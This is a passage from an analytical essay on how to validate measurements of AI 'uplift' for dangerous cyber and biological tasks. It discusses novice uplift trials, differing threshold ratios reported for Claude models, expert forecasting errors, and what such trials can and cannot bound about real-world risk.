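Researchers could build such a record by scoring several models on simulated networks, then running all of them against the same real networks with the owners' permission and counting the successes. AISI plans to track how AI-assisted test attacks perform on real systems. The results would be most useful if the real networks had security teams that did not know when the tests would happen, since attackers normally face a team that has not been warned.

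### What can stand in for the criterion

Biology has no equivalent of an authorized attack, so researchers rely on partial substitutes. One is to check the links they can observe, such as whether help on a written test carries over to hands-on work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Hong and colleagues' estimate for hands-on tasks is much lower, at 1.4. Correlations with simulator scores similarly weaken as the outcomes measured get closer to the patient.

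The two numbers are not directly comparable, however, because one measures correct answers and the other completed tasks, and the participants were different people. A ratio also depends on how well people do without help. On one of the hands-on tasks, 55 per cent of the internet group succeeded, so even perfect help could not have multiplied the success rate by more than about 1.8. A better study would give the same participants both the written problems and the laboratory tasks, and check whether those who gained most on the written problems also did best on the laboratory tasks.

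*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers use automated tests as surrogates for uplift, alongside studies of people. Researchers could check these surrogates against trials like Hong's, but even a surrogate that predicted the trials' results perfectly would share their gaps.

When the task is harmless, as in Hong's trial, an assessor who doesn't know which participants had AI help can check whether each one completed it. But researchers have to assume that the harmless task is about as hard as the dangerous one and needs the same skills. They can't test that assumption by having the same people attempt both, as they do when they compare a simulated gallbladder removal with a real one.

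Experts can assess steps that no trial may include, for example by reading a participant's written plan and judging whether it would work. Anthropic uses trials of this kind and set a threshold of twice the score achieved without AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 reached 1.82 times that score and its successor, Opus 4.5, reached 1.97 times. But *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4, apparently from a different trial, so the same model can fall above or below the threshold depending on the study.

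No one can check whether a threshold ratio of 2 separates safe models from dangerous ones, whereas the McGill researchers could check their simulator's pass mark against ratings of real operations. The threshold may be a sensible point at which to take more precautions, but ratios of 1.97 and 2.03 should not lead to very different beliefs about the risk.

Experts' forecasts have also been wrong about results that were later observed. Specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12 per cent of Hong's internet group and 27 per cent of the language-model group to complete the core tasks. The trial's data are compatible with the first forecast but not the second, because 5.2 per cent of the language-model group completed the tasks, with a 95 per cent interval reaching only about 13 per cent. On Zero Energy, experts instead underestimated the models. AISI had predicted that no model released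 in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If experts can err in both directions, even about a test they helped design, their estimates for steps nobody has observed should have wide margins of error.

Historical cases are the only substitute that involves real attackers, and they are mainly useful for showing at which step attempts failed. If most past groups failed because they could not get materials, a trial that supplies the materials leaves out the most important barrier. Hong's design tests the right barrier if the groups failed at practical work instead. But the known cases are a biased sample, because investigators are more likely to discover groups that were careless or nearly succeeded. Cases from before language models also can't show which barriers AI would remove.

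### Do these results limit the risk?

Hong and colleagues argue that their results give policy discussions an empirical baseline, because the upper limit of 2.62 makes a very large average benefit on each task unlikely. The trial also supports a logical argument that the risk is limited. Completing a whole project requires completing every necessary part, so the chance of completing the whole can't be higher than the chance of completing any one part. Only about 5 per cent of the language-model group completed the core tasks, even though they had a laboratory, materials and no need for secrecy. Similar people attempting the whole project would presumably succeed less often.

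This argument is sound for people like the participants, with the same models and the same amount of time. But participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, and a determined person could spend far longer. A group could include someone with training, and newer models may help more. An attacker might also find a route that avoids the tested tasks. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees stressed that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule it out on the others. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

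The other position is that the untested steps could make the true uplift larger or smaller than the measured one. Suppose 5 per cent of people could complete the tested part without AI and 7 per cent with it, and that one in a hundred of those could also complete the rest. The overall chance of success would rise from 5 to 7 in 10,000, a 1.4-fold uplift. If AI also tripled success in the untested part, the chance with AI would be 21 in 10,000, a 4.2-fold uplift. If it gave misleading advice there and halved success, the chance would be 3.5 in 10,000, lower than without AI.

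In all three cases, the overall chance of success stays far below the 7 per cent measured in the tested part, so the trial sets an upper limit on success for people and conditions like those it studied, but not on uplift or the total number of attacks. That total also depends on how many people try, and a trial with paid participants can't show whether a helpful model would persuade more people to make an attempt.

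Researchers can still learn from repeating the same trial with newer models. If completion in the language-model group rose from 5 to 30 per cent while the internet group stayed the same, that would be a reason for more caution, even though nobody could convert the rise into a probability of an attack. Participants in the later trial might do better partly because people have become more skilled at using AI. A trial meant to inform a decision about one model would therefore need a third group using the older models, which developers would have to keep available.
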